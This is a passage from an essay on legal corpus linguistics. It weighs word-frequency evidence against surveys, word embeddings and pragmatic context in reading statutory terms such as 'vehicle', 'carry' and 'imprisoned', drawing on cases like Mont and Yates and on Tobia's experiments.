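A better test would hold the event fixed and examine only the choice of word. Herenstein considers two ways to do this. The first is to measure how often people fire one shot or several and adjust the count of "discharge" accordingly. He doubts this would work, because police officers, hunters and gang members use guns differently, and nobody has a principled way to measure newsworthiness. The second is to compare "discharge" with synonyms such as "fire" and "shoot". If those verbs also appear mostly with single shots, the count for "discharge" probably reflects how people use guns. He recommends this comparison to defenders of the method and predicts that it would give them more reason to doubt frequency.

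In *Corpus Linguistics as a Tool in Legal Interpretation*, Solan and Gales (2017) proposed a similar test called "double dissociation". They think the case for relying on a corpus is strongest when it shows both that one sense of the disputed word is much more common than the other and that people generally use different words to express the less common sense.

The second condition isolates word choice. Take every mention of some event, whatever word the writer used, and ask what share of them contain the disputed word. The number of events and the amount of coverage appear on both sides of the division, so they cancel:

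$$\frac{\text{events} \times \text{mentions per event} \times \text{share with the word}}{\text{events} \times \text{mentions per event}} = \text{share with the word}$$

In the flood example the answer is 70 percent for the pipes and 70 percent for the storms, which is the right result.

The test also shows that the evidence on "carry" is incomplete, because Lee and Mouritsen searched only for that word. They found only five lines in which someone carried a gun in a car. If news reports contained just six sentences about people taking guns in cars, "carry" would be the normal word. If there were five hundred, most of them with "transport" or "have", a drafter who wanted to cover guns in cars would probably have chosen another verb. The evidence on "interpreter" is better in this respect, because English has a familiar alternative, "translator", for someone who works on written texts.

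Lee and Mouritsen applied the full test to *Mont v. United States* (2019). Under federal law, a released prisoner's term of supervision pauses while the person "is imprisoned in connection with a conviction". The Supreme Court had to decide whether this includes pretrial jail time that a court later counts towards the sentence. The majority cited dictionaries and held that it does. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the phrase most naturally meant prison after a conviction, and pointed out that Congress regularly uses "imprisoned" that way.

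Lee and Mouritsen began by counting how "imprisoned" was used in 200 lines from each of two corpora. In the US Code, the collection of federal statutes, 195 lines were about custody after a conviction and none were about custody without one. In general American English from the 1990s, only 30 lines were about custody after a conviction and 55 were about custody without one. Most of the others were about foreign legal systems or didn't make clear whether there had been a conviction. A court that chose the most frequent sense in general English would therefore have sided with the majority. Lee and Mouritsen nevertheless write that the word almost always refers to custody after a conviction when the context is clear enough to tell. Their figures support this for the Code but contradict it for general English.

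For the second half of the test, they chose four near-synonyms from thesauruses and read 200 lines of each in both corpora. They then estimated how often each word was used about custody without a conviction by multiplying its total uses by the share of sampled lines that were about it. "Imprisoned", for example, appeared 1,220 times in the general corpus, and 27.5 percent of its sampled lines were about custody without a conviction, which gives about 336 uses. The five words together give about 1,195 such uses, so "imprisoned" accounts for 28 percent of them.

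| Word | Uses in general English, 1990s | Sampled lines about custody without conviction | Share of all such mentions, general English | Share of all such mentions, US Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imprisoned | 1,220 | 27.5% | 28% | 0% |
| confined | 2,376 | 16% | 32% | 12% |
| detained | 800 | 40.5% | 27% | 86% |
| jailed | 689 | 14.5% | 8% | 0% |
| incarcerated | 502 | 11% | 5% | 2% |

In the Code, Congress nearly always uses "detained" or "confined" for people in custody without a conviction. For custody after a conviction, it uses "imprisoned" 88 percent of the time. A sample of 200 of the 6,381 uses of "imprisoned" found none that referred to custody without a conviction. Because this was only a sample, Congress could plausibly use "imprisoned" for such custody as much as 8 percent of the time, which is still far below 88 percent. The difference can't be explained by a lack of references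 to custody without a conviction, since the other words appear in that role about 1,100 times.

In general English, by contrast, "imprisoned" makes up 28 percent of the mentions of custody without a conviction and about a third of the mentions of custody after one, so writers choose it almost as readily for the first as for the second. The original count favored custody without a conviction, 55 lines to 30, because people write about that kind of custody more often. By Lee and Mouritsen's estimates, the five words refer to it about 2.2 times as often as to custody after a conviction. The choice of "imprisoned" slightly reduces that difference, multiplying the ratio by about 0.83 to give the observed ratio of roughly 1.8. A judge who read the 55 and the 30 as evidence of what "imprisoned" means would commit the frequency fallacy, because those counts mostly reflect which kind of custody writers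 in the 1990s were writing about.

Lee and Mouritsen conclude that "imprison" is a very unusual word for custody before a conviction. That fits the Code, but in general English only "confined" is more common for custody without a conviction, and only slightly. They accept that their evidence can't refute the majority, which asked only what the word may include. The answer to *Mont* then depends on whether to follow Congress's usage, which favors the dissent, or the public's, which gives it little help. Lee and Mouritsen leave that choice to legal theory. The category "custody without a conviction" is also imprecise because it can include people who never face trial, and the statute's extra words "in connection with" may widen its scope.

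Double dissociation is a clear improvement on a simple count, but it depends on the list of alternatives. Five words for locking someone up are easy to find. As Herenstein points out, it is much harder to know which activities to search for if "commerce" might include every kind of production, and people who disagree about the word's meaning will probably disagree about the list.

### Starting from the facts instead of the word

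Klapper (2019), in *(Mis)judging Ordinary Meaning?*, bases a general defense of corpora on the same idea. He accepts that the frequency fallacy is a fallacy, and even calls this self-evident, but he blames it on the way lawyers use a corpus. They treat it like a dictionary, starting with the word in the statute and asking which facts it covers, a method Klapper calls "extension". He recommends "abstraction", which starts with the facts of the case, picks out their important qualities and asks what term people would use for them. Klapper proposes to separate facts about language from facts about the world by having the researcher look for sentences about similar facts, both with and without the statutory word.

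*Yates v. United States* (2015), one of his examples, shows how much the direction matters. A fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from inspectors, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. If we start from the phrase, a fish clearly qualifies, because one can touch it. But hardly anyone starting from what the fisherman threw away would describe it as a tangible object. The Supreme Court ruled for the fisherman.

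Abstraction handles the flood example as well as double dissociation does, because both start with water in a basement and look at what people call it. How often hurricanes appear in the news therefore doesn't affect the result. Klapper also recommends using the corpus qualitatively rather than quantitatively, which would avoid some of the false precision of percentages based on a few dozen lines.

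Counting words can mislead when a law uses a general word, because people usually describe things more specifically than laws do. A reporter who sees an ambulance drive into a park will write "ambulance", and would write "vehicle" only to avoid repeating the word or because the type of vehicle was unclear. If we start from the facts and count the words used to describe them, "vehicle" will have a low share for ambulances, and probably for cars too, although everyone agrees that both are vehicles. Legislators choose general words so that they don't have to list everything they want to cover. Double dissociation has the same problem if the list of alternatives includes more specific terms. A low share is therefore good evidence against a reading only when the alternatives are about as general as the statutory word, as "detained" is for "imprisoned".

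Both tests also measure writers' choices, whereas ordinary meaning is about what readers understand. Someone who reads the word "vehicle" on the sign at the park gate has to decide whether it covers an ambulance, not think of a name for one.

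## Do corpus counts agree with what people understand?

The direct way to learn whether readers think an aeroplane is a vehicle is to ask them. In 2018 Lee and Mouritsen instead tried to infer it from what people write, using the News on the Web corpus. Sytsma reviews their analysis in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*. The top fifty collocates of "vehicle" included "electric", "motor" and "traffic", but neither "bicycle" nor "airplane". Lee and Mouritsen then read 100 random concordance lines. The vehicle was an automobile in 91 of them, and none was about a bicycle, an aeroplane or any of Hart's other doubtful cases.

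A sample of 100 random lines could by chance miss a use that made up as much as 3 percent of the total, so they also searched for lines that contained "vehicle" together with "bicycle" or "airplane". They found a few that used "vehicle" for a bicycle and none that used it for an airplane, and wondered whether the word could still mean an airplane.

Tobia ran four experiments to see whether evidence of this kind leads people to the answers they would give anyway.

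### Is a car an ailac?

The first experiment used 206 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Tobia asked them about ten things: a vehicle, an automobile, a car, a bus, a truck, a bicycle, an aeroplane, an ambulance, a golf cart and a toy car. One group answered questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" A second group worked from a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something" or "an agent of transmission". The third group was given corpus evidence, made up of most of Lee and Mouritsen's fifty collocates and nine concordance lines.

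For the people who received a definition or corpus evidence, Tobia replaced the word "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac". They read about "hybrid electric ailacs" and then had to say whether a car is an ailac. Everyone already knows that a car is a vehicle, so people who recognised the word could have answered correctly without using the definition or evidence. Some participants may have guessed the word anyway, since one line mentioned a "Motor Ailacs Division". But guessing would have made their answers more like those of the people who saw the plain word, so the true difference between the groups is probably larger than the one Tobia measured.

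Over 90 percent of the plain-word group said that automobiles, cars, buses, trucks and golf carts are vehicles. About 85 percent said the same of an ambulance, 75 percent of an aeroplane and 65 percent of a bicycle, and more than 75 percent said that a toy car is not a vehicle. The dictionary group gave broadly similar answers, but the corpus group did not. Most of the corpus group accepted cars and trucks, but only half accepted a bus. Most rejected bicycles, golf carts and aeroplanes, although the collocates included "aerial", "launch" and "lunar", which might have suggested that some ailacs fly. In all, the corpus evidence was too narrow for five of the ten objects.

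Tobia suspected that people were learning about prototypes from the corpus evidence. Psychologists have found that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one, and that they name typical members first when asked for examples. But being typical of a category is different from belonging to it. Tobia cites a 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman in which people judged four to be a better example of an even number than thirty-four, though presumably they all knew that thirty-four is even.

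In the second experiment, 82 new participants rated each of the ten objects from 1 to 7 on two statements, that it is "a prototypical vehicle" and that it is "technically a vehicle". Tobia then correlated these ratings with the share of each earlier group that had said yes to each object. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly.

| Answers in the first experiment | Correlation with "prototypical" | Correlation with "technically" |
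|---|---|---|
| Corpus evidence | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary definition | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Plain word | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The corpus answers follow the ratings of what is typical, while the dictionary answers follow the ratings of what technically belongs. The comparison covers only ten objects, however, and the difference between the two corpus correlations is not quite significant on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.066). More strikingly, people who were asked only whether something is a vehicle answered almost exactly as if they had been asked whether it is technically a vehicle.

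### Judges, law students and nine more words

In Tobia's third experiment, judges, law students and members of the public gave very similar answers about which objects were vehicles, both when they used the plain word and when they used a dictionary definition or corpus evidence. Tobia wrote to about 700 American judges, 96 of whom took part, and also recruited 232 law students from Harvard, Yale and Columbia and 201 members of the public. They judged 25 objects, including a canoe, a zip line and Fuller's truck on its pedestal. Every judge in the plain-word group called a bus a vehicle, but only 68 percent of the judges with corpus evidence did. Most judges with the dictionary definition accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder, which hardly anyone would ordinarily call a vehicle. Among participants given the plain word, each population split roughly in half over the canoe.

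The fourth experiment, with 2,835 participants, tested whether "vehicle" was a special case. It added "carry", "interpreter", "labor", "tangible object", "weapon", "animal", "clothing", "food" and "furniture", with 25 things to classify for each term. Tobia also switched to another corpus, another dictionary and another invented word, "krob".

To measure how often the evidence misled people, Tobia counted an object as part of the ordinary meaning if enough of the plain-word group accepted it, using cutoffs of 50, 75 and 90 percent. A bus is a vehicle at all three cutoffs, so the 32 percent of corpus judges who rejected it were wrong. The table gives the average error over all the objects. Its last column uses no cutoff and gives the average gap between the percentage who said yes with the evidence and the percentage who said yes with the plain word.

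| Participants and evidence | 50% cutoff | 75% cutoff | 90% cutoff | Gap in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, corpus, "vehicle" | 30.3% | 22.8% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Judges, dictionary, "vehicle" | 29.9% | 43.3% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Public, corpus, ten words | 41.9% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 25.1% |
| Public, full dictionary entry, ten words | 34.2% | 36.4% | 41.3% | 18.4% |

Tobia puts the average error rate at 20 to 35 percent of verdicts. That is too low for corpus evidence on the ten words, where about 40 percent of verdicts were wrong under every cutoff. For the hardest objects, he puts the error rate at 80 to 100 percent. The 100 percent figure comes from judges who used the dictionary. Among judges who used corpus evidence, 81 percent wrongly rejected the aeroplane under the 50 percent cutoff.

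The cutoffs make corpus and dictionary evidence look worse than it is. If 65 percent of people call a bicycle a vehicle, the 50 percent cutoff counts it as one, so the other 35 percent are marked wrong even if they have seen no evidence. The measure in the last column avoids this problem. Tobia describes it as generous to corpora and dictionaries, but it seems fairer. On that measure, corpus evidence still moved the answers by 22 to 25 percentage points in every population he tested. These figures apply to someone who relies on the evidence alone, and Tobia says they don't estimate how often real judges get a case wrong.

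Justices Breyer and Ginsburg disagreed about whether someone "carries a firearm" by having it in a vehicle. Most people given corpus evidence said that someone who takes a gun to a gang fight carries a firearm, but fewer said this of someone who drives to a drug deal with a gun in the rear of the car. People given the dictionary applied the phrase more broadly.

Tobia finds the same split in scholarship on the Constitution's limits on officials' "emoluments." A survey of forty founding-era dictionaries supported a broad sense of the word, while a corpus study favored the narrow sense of profit from an office. This example fits his pattern less well than he suggests, because the narrow sense was more common only in the study's legal and elite texts. In its corpus of ordinary language, the broad sense was 20 percent more common.

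### The nonappearance fallacy

Tobia illustrates the nonappearance fallacy with a lawyer who searches thousands of texts, finds no aeroplane described as a "vehicle", and concludes that an aeroplane isn't a vehicle.

People write more about cars than about aeroplanes, but not by nearly enough to make this the same problem as in the flood example. Sytsma counted 324,960 uses of "car", "automobile" and their plurals in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, against 86,794 for "plane" and "airplane" and 51,848 for "bike" and "bicycle". If writers called all of these "vehicles" equally often, a sample with 91 cars should have contained about 24 aeroplanes and 15 bicycles. These estimates are rough, because the figures come from different corpora and "plane" has other meanings. Lee and Mouritsen's sample had no aeroplanes or bicycles, so writers do seem to avoid calling them "vehicles".

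Tobia has a good explanation of why corpus counts agree with what people understand. Using a general word for a particular thing suggests that the thing is typical. Someone who shouts "Look at that bird!" is probably pointing at a robin or a sparrow, because a person who saw a penguin would say "penguin". Similarly, calling an aeroplane a "vehicle" is true but unhelpful.

Justice Thomas's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) may be an example of the fallacy. He noted that the phrase "expectation of privacy" does not appear in the founders' papers or in early American newspapers, and used this to argue that a "search" in the Fourth Amendment did not originally mean a violation of such an expectation. The phrase's absence is good evidence that nobody used it, but much weaker evidence about which acts people at the time would have called a search.

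### Is a survey the right yardstick?

In their 2021 reply to Tobia, Lee and Mouritsen mainly object that he treats the plain-word answers as the truth about ordinary meaning without defending the choice. A survey records what people do in the unusual situation of being questioned by a researcher, which is only indirect evidence of what they know about their language. The sociolinguist William Labov called this problem the observer's paradox, because linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them and can find out only by observing. People also report their own usage badly, and may try to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Corpora contain language that people produced for their own reasons. When a survey and a corpus disagree, Lee and Mouritsen see no obvious reason to believe the survey.

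These are real problems with surveys. About 5 percent of Tobia's lay participants said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, so some of them were not paying attention. But most of the research Lee and Mouritsen cite is about whether people can judge if a sentence is grammatical or describe how they speak. Tobia asked people to apply a word to an object, which is also what a cyclist has to do at the park gate. The task is artificial, but it is closer to reading a rule than writing a newspaper article is. Lee and Mouritsen accept that a corpus offers only indirect evidence of the picture a word calls up in someone's mind.

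They also complain that Tobia never told participants what he meant by ordinary meaning. Some may have answered yes if "vehicle" was a possible word for the object, and others only if the object was typical, and we can't tell which. This objection would be serious without the second experiment, where the correlation of 0.99 suggests that most people were thinking of what technically counts, as Sytsma also points out.

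Their complaint about context is stronger. People read the word "vehicle" in a registration law, an insurance policy or a park rule, and it may cover different things in each. Tobia did test a version in which a town bans "vehicles in the park". According to Sytsma, the results were much the same, except that slightly less than half of the participants now thought the rule covered bicycles. Klapper and two colleagues tested a similar rule in several versions, and across all of them 80 percent of participants thought it covered cars, 66 percent mopeds and 31 percent bicycles. Corpus evidence that excludes bicycles therefore matches how people understand the park rule better than how they understand the word alone. Even with that context, however, it doesn't match what they understand about aeroplanes or buses.

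A corpus search can take some account of context too. Lee and Mouritsen suggest looking for "vehicle" as something that a person registers or insures. But as Sytsma notes, the more specific the context, the fewer examples there are, and a corpus may contain hardly any sentences about banning vehicles from parks. A survey can quote the whole rule, but Lee and Mouritsen warn that people may then answer according to the result they want. Someone who dislikes insurance companies might read "vehicle" broadly in a policy. Klapper and his colleagues found that people who approved less of the rule tended to read it more broadly, or the other way round, though they think researchers can partly correct for this by also asking about approval.

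Lee and Mouritsen also object to Tobia's materials. He gave participants a broad definition of "vehicle", although dictionaries also have a narrow one, "automobile", so the dictionary group unsurprisingly accepted many things as vehicles. The criticism is fair for the first three experiments. In the fourth, he used the first full definition in Merriam-Webster, so he did not select it himself, but Lee and Mouritsen ask why he used only the first.

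The corpus group saw nine lines and a list of collocates, much less than a careful researcher would read. More lines of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Lee and Mouritsen's own 100 lines contained no aeroplanes or bicycles, so a participant who read them all would have had even more reason to think that ailacs are cars. A search aimed at the disputed object, like the one in which Lee and Mouritsen found the bicycles, might have helped, but a participant who doesn't know what an ailac is can't think of that search. Disguising the word isolates the evidence, as Tobia intended, but it also keeps participants from using the knowledge of English that a judge would use to decide what to search for.

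### Did anyone argue from absence?

Lee and Mouritsen say that the charge of a nonappearance fallacy misstates their view, and that they never proposed excluding a use because a corpus lacks it. Sytsma agrees that they did not make that argument. Lee and Mouritsen thought the missing aeroplanes raised a question, but did not conclude that aeroplanes aren't vehicles.

Their 2018 article is more open to criticism than this suggests. They questioned whether an aeroplane was a possible "vehicle" and wrote that some meanings that seem possible "are unattested and may not be current". They also doubted whether an "interpreter" could be someone who translates documents. Elsewhere in the article, in a passage they quote in their reply, they say that aeroplanes do appear in the data as possible but unusual vehicles. They add that if the most common use is the ordinary one, the ordinary meaning of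 "vehicle" is "automobile". A court that accepted this condition would let aeroplanes into the park because they are rare in the corpus. So Lee and Mouritsen did not commit the fallacy, but they did treat absence as a reason for doubt, and they offered courts a test that excludes rare uses as well as absent ones.

The doubt was unnecessary in any case. Sytsma searched a more varied corpus and found bicycles and aeroplanes described as vehicles, including "great winged vehicles called airplanes". He even found an example in the News on the Web corpus for the years that Lee and Mouritsen had searched, in which commercial aeroplanes are "the preferred vehicle for moving gold". (That one is debatable, because "vehicle" there may just mean "means".)

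He then looked for the other things in Tobia's survey. In about fifteen minutes he found at least one example for everything that most people had called a vehicle, except the Second World War truck. After searching longer, he found a wartime jeep. Of the things that most people had rejected, he found only canoes and drones. Sytsma concludes that surveys and corpora largely agree, and that researchers should use both.

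The agreement is impressive, but it comes from a different use of the corpus. Lee and Mouritsen asked how often "vehicle" refers to each thing, whereas Sytsma asked whether it ever does. His approach is much better at finding the limits of a word, but it isn't a reliable test. More than 80 percent of Tobia's lay participants said that a drone is not a vehicle, although "unmanned aerial vehicle" is a standard name for one. Rare things will also be missing. The blue pitta is a bird, for example, but a corpus may contain no text that calls it one.

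### Comparing features instead of counting examples

Tobia later helped design a method that works even if the blue pitta never appears in the corpus. In *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, Gries, Slocum and Tobia (2024) argue that lawyers should stop looking for lists of things people call vehicles and look instead for the features that make something a vehicle.

They first argue that collocates are not a reliable guide to a thing's typical features. Lee and Mouritsen took "motor" and "fuel" as signs that the usual vehicle is a car. But "electric" and "plug-in" were the first and third collocates on their list, and nobody concludes that the usual vehicle is electric. People write "electric vehicle" because most vehicles are not electric, and they hardly ever write "round wheel" because readers already assume that wheels are round. A frequent collocate can therefore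 indicate a typical feature or an untypical one, and the most typical features may not appear at all.

Gries and colleagues use an idea from prototype research called cue validity, which measures how well a feature predicts membership of a category. Suppose we examine 100 birds and 100 other things, and find that all the birds have beaks and so do two of the others. The cue validity of a beak is then

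$$P(\text{bird} \mid \text{beak}) = \frac{100}{102} \approx 0.98$$

The paper uses six features for "vehicle": wheels, an engine, an internal combustion engine, a steering wheel, the ability to carry people or goods, and being designed for roads. Researchers could measure the cue validity of each by reading hundreds of concordance lines and recording which features each thing has. That would take a very long time, so the paper demonstrates the method only with made-up data and offers a shortcut.

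The shortcut uses embeddings. A program processes a large amount of text and gives each word a list of numbers, its embedding, which depends on the words that appear around it. Words that keep similar company get similar lists, even if they never occur together. "Moped" and "scooter" would be alike because both appear near words like "ride" and "helmet". A common measure of the similarity of two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

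$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Gries and colleagues took word embeddings from a model trained on 840 billion words of web text. They averaged each candidate word's similarity to the words for each of the six features. Similarity is close to 1 for words used in very similar ways and close to 0 for unrelated ones. "Car" scored 0.57, "truck" 0.55, "aeroplane" 0.39, "forklift" 0.31, "table" 0.19 and "glove" 0.17.

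The order is sensible, and the method can score an aeroplane even if nobody calls it a vehicle. It is less clear what the score means, because an aeroplane falls roughly halfway between a table and a car, and the method has no cutoff above which something is a vehicle. Gries and colleagues suggest comparing scores with past decisions, so that if a court has already accepted something with a lower score, there is a case for accepting the aeroplane. The features also favor cars, because a boat can carry people without wheels, a steering wheel or a road. A score built this way may mostly measure how much something resembles a prototype, which was Tobia's complaint about corpus evidence. Gries and colleagues give scores for only a handful of words and call for more validation. The 25 objects in Tobia's survey would be an obvious place to start.

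Their other example is whether a 1950s rule about vehicles would cover the Segway, a motorised two-wheeler that did not exist then. No embedding from that decade can include the word, so they listed the Segway's features by hand and weighted each by its similarity to "vehicle" in American texts from the 1950s. The Segway scored 0.31, below cars and trucks at 0.37 but above aeroplanes at 0.26 and forklifts at 0.23.

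Here the result depends heavily on the hand-made list. It gives the Segway a steering wheel, though a Segway has a handlebar. It also lists forklifts as designed for roads but unable to carry people or goods, although forklifts are made to carry goods. If we reverse those two entries, the forklift has the same features as the aeroplane and gets the same score.

Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, develops the proposal further, again with one model trained on the web as of 2014 and one trained on American English from the 1950s. He prefers embeddings to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because he thinks embeddings make the analysis easier to replicate and can handle words newer than the texts. He also expects courts to find embeddings cheaper and quicker to adopt than their current practice. That seems optimistic, since he and his colleagues warned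 in 2024 that the method requires extensive expertise in programming and statistics.

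## What do the situation and the speaker's purpose add?

Corpus searches, surveys and word embeddings provide evidence about what a word means to speakers in general. People following an instruction usually also know who gave it and where, and often what it was for. This knowledge can outweigh frequency even when one sense of a word is much more common than the others.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how a speaker's meaning differs from the meaning of the words. In *Meaning* (1957), he proposed roughly that speakers mean something by an utterance when they intend it to have some effect on a listener, such as a new belief, and intend this to happen because the listener recognizes that intention. He compared two ways of showing a man that someone is being too familiar with his wife. A photograph of the two together would inform the husband even if he didn't realize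 that anyone wanted him to know, but a drawing would inform him only if he realized that the person who drew it was trying to tell him something. Speech works like the drawing, so listeners have to work out what the speaker is trying to do.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice described how listeners work out what speakers mean but don't say. A motorist has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The motorist assumes the passer-by is trying to help, and directions to a closed garage would be no help, so he concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. The passer-by didn't say so, and the sentence would be true even if the garage were shut. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature. It depends on a general expectation that speakers cooperate by giving as much information as the listener needs, not saying what they believe is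 false, sticking to the point and speaking clearly. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding that the garage may be shut.

Semantics is the study of what words mean, and pragmatics is the study of what people infer beyond that from the situation and the speaker's purpose. Gries and Slocum (2018) apply this distinction to legal texts in *Ordinary Meaning and Corpus Linguistics*. They point out that writers can't reasonably expect readers to recognize an intention unless they think the readers have enough clues to it. When writers leave something out, it is often because they can expect readers to know it already.

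### Soup meat and dice

In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), Francis Lieber, a German-born American jurist, showed how much a listener has to infer from an everyday order. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber listed eight things the servant has to work out. The money is for the meat and isn't a present. He should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, at a fair price, from the usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should bring back the change, and the meat is for the family, not for him.

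Hardly any of this concerns the senses of a word. A corpus might help the servant choose the kind of meat, since it would show which cuts people generally put in soup. But if nine recipes out of ten use beef and this family has always used mutton, the servant should buy mutton.

Lieber added that spelling out all eight points would not have solved the housekeeper's problem, because each would have needed further explanation, such as how much a fair price is or how far away a convenient stall can be. At some point she has to rely on the servant's knowledge of the household.

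In a similar example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the follower gets it wrong. Someone asks him to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Surely he need not have. People haven't considered most of the ways someone could follow their instructions, so what they intend depends on what they are trying to achieve as well as on what they are thinking about at the time.

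Counting uses of "game" would not reveal the mistake of teaching the children to gamble with dice. Gambling with dice is a game in the ordinary sense, and a large corpus would contain plenty of examples. In American news, "game" probably refers most often to a sports match, but nobody would conclude that the children must watch one. If we searched only sentences that also mention children, dice might become rare. But an old game played with sheep's knucklebones would be rarer still, and the parents would probably be delighted with it. They might object, however, to a violent video game that millions of children play.

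The dice are unsuitable because most parents don't want their children to learn to gamble. A large corpus surely contains complaints from parents about gambling, but we would have to read them to learn what they tell us about parents. The complaints would not show up in the count as a separate sense of "game".

### Combining the words with the situation

A formula can express the listener's reasoning. It is a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

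$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{words, situation}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{intention}) \times P(\text{intention} \mid \text{situation})$$

The vertical bar means "given", and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". For each possible intention, we multiply the chance that a speaker with that intention would use these words by the chance that a speaker in this situation would have that intention. We then scale the results so they add up to 100 percent.

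Suppose the owner of a piano workshop tells a new assistant to "clean the keys". In a corpus, 80 percent of the uses of "keys" refer to door keys and 20 percent to piano keys. But in this workshop, when the owner wants one kind or the other cleaned, there is a 95 percent chance that it's the piano keys. The owner would call either kind "keys", so we can set the factor for word choice to 1 for both.

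| Calculation | Piano keys | Door keys | Chance of piano keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus share alone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Words and situation | 1 × 0.95 | 1 × 0.05 | 95% |
| Words, situation and corpus share | 1 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 1 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 83% |

The right answer is 95 percent. An assistant who relied on the corpus would polish the door keys and would probably be wrong.

The last row is a mistake because it multiplies by the corpus share. As with floods and burst pipes, that share depends on how often each thing comes up as well as on what people call it. Door keys account for 80 percent of the uses because people in general have more occasion to write about them, which is no reason to think that the owner of a piano workshop is talking about them. The figure of 95 percent already allows for how often each kind of key needs cleaning there. The result of 83 percent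 would be correct only if owners were a quarter as likely to say "keys" when they wanted their piano keys cleaned as when they wanted their door keys cleaned, and we have assumed that they are equally likely to.

Word choice can matter. If owners who want the piano keys cleaned say "keyboard" half the time, while those who want the door keys cleaned always say "keys", then hearing "keys" makes the door keys slightly more likely. The piano keys now get a weight of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the door keys 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the chance that the owner means the piano keys falls from 95 percent to about 90 percent.

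The words can also rule out an intention that the situation makes very likely. Gries and Slocum imagine a park where there has been a series of dog attacks. A court decides that the park's rule against vehicles is meant to protect visitors, and concludes that a dangerous dog is a "vehicle". They expect many commentators would harshly criticize this decision, even if there were some evidence that the council wanted "vehicle" to have a very broad meaning.

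The formula gives the same result. Suppose the council was nine times as likely to want a ban on dangerous dogs as a ban on cars. If drafters use "vehicle" in half of all bans on cars but in one in a million bans on dogs, the odds that "no vehicles" is about dogs are about 1 to 55,000. Purpose therefore can't make words mean anything at all. It matters most when the words fit several intentions about equally well, as "game" and "keys" do.

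### When frequency is still useful

Frequency is much more useful when we know little about the situation. If someone finds a note on a bus that says "clean the keys", door keys are the better guess. 80 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this is right if people who drop notes on buses write about roughly the same things as people whose texts are in the corpus.

The finder can then improve on that estimate. Suppose the note is on the back of a receipt from a music shop, and such a receipt is ten times as likely if the writer meant piano keys. The odds that the writer meant piano keys rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71 percent. The finder is right to combine the corpus share with the receipt, because the corpus share is the starting point and the receipt is new information. In the workshop, we already had a direct estimate for the situation, so the corpus share added nothing.

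Frequency can also matter indirectly, because speakers anticipate how listeners will understand them. Suppose the owner leaves the instruction for an agency cleaner who has never seen the workshop. An owner who wanted the piano keys cleaned would probably realize that the cleaner might think of door keys, and would write "piano keys". If the owner wrote only "keys", that is some evidence that the owner meant door keys.

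The best argument for using frequency in law is probably that legislators have a reason to avoid rare senses or signal them clearly, because they write for strangers, many of whom will read the law decades later. But this argument depends on legislators noticing the ambiguity. They may not have thought of a gun in a glove compartment, just as Wittgenstein's parent didn't think of dice.

Ordinary meaning and intended meaning also depend on different information about the situation. Lieber's servant can use everything he knows about the housekeeper, but a court that wants to know what a law conveys to the public can use only what the public could reasonably know. Holmes made much the same distinction with his example of the gold watch.

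### What a concordance line leaves out

Gries and Slocum treat ordinary meaning as a default that context can override. A court first works out the ordinary meaning of the words. It then accepts that meaning, rejects it in favor of an unusual one, or makes it more precise if it doesn't settle the dispute. They think this makes judges more accountable, because a judge who departs from the default has to explain why.

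In *Johnson v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court acknowledged that it was departing from the usual preference for ordinary meaning. A federal law allowed a judge to "revoke" a released prisoner's term of supervision and send the person back to prison, and the question was whether the judge could also order more supervision afterwards. "Revoke" usually means cancel, which suggests that nothing remains of the original term. The Court chose a rarer sense, closer to "call back", because it fitted the rest of the text and the policy of the law better. The justices already knew that this sense was rare, and a corpus count would presumably have confirmed it.

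Slocum and Gries (2020), in *Judging Corpus Linguistics*, argue that a corpus is mainly useful for providing facts about words that hold across many contexts, so judges must combine these facts with the particular context of the statute. Slocum and Gries also think a corpus is better for estimating how ordinary readers will understand a text than for inferring what its authors intended.

Steven Piantadosi, Harry Tily and Edward Gibson argued in 2012 that an efficient language will contain words that are ambiguous out of context, because speakers don't need to say what the situation already makes clear. A concordance line is likely to omit this information, which is one reason context is so hard to recover from a corpus. Some of the lines about carrying guns that Lee and Mouritsen couldn't classify may have been clear to the newspaper's original readers, who had the rest of the article and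 had perhaps followed the story for days.

A legal text also does something different from a news story. A reporter who writes that a man carried a gun is describing an event, whereas a legislature that uses the same verb may add five years to someone's sentence. Bernstein (2020), in *Legal Corpus Linguistics and the Half Empirical Attitude*, argues that lawyers who use corpora ignore the conditions that give legal language its authority and the institutions in which particular speakers address particular audiences in particular kinds of text. Lee and Mouritsen accept that people may use "carry a firearm" differently when they are forbidding the act.

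Bernstein traces the problem to a mismatch between method and goal. Linguists use a corpus to support claims about the language in that corpus. Lawyers use it to support the claim that a court ought to read a law in a certain way, which no count can establish by itself. She is right, but dictionaries and surveys can't establish that by themselves either. A judge can accept her objection and still treat the count as one piece of evidence, though not as the court's decision.

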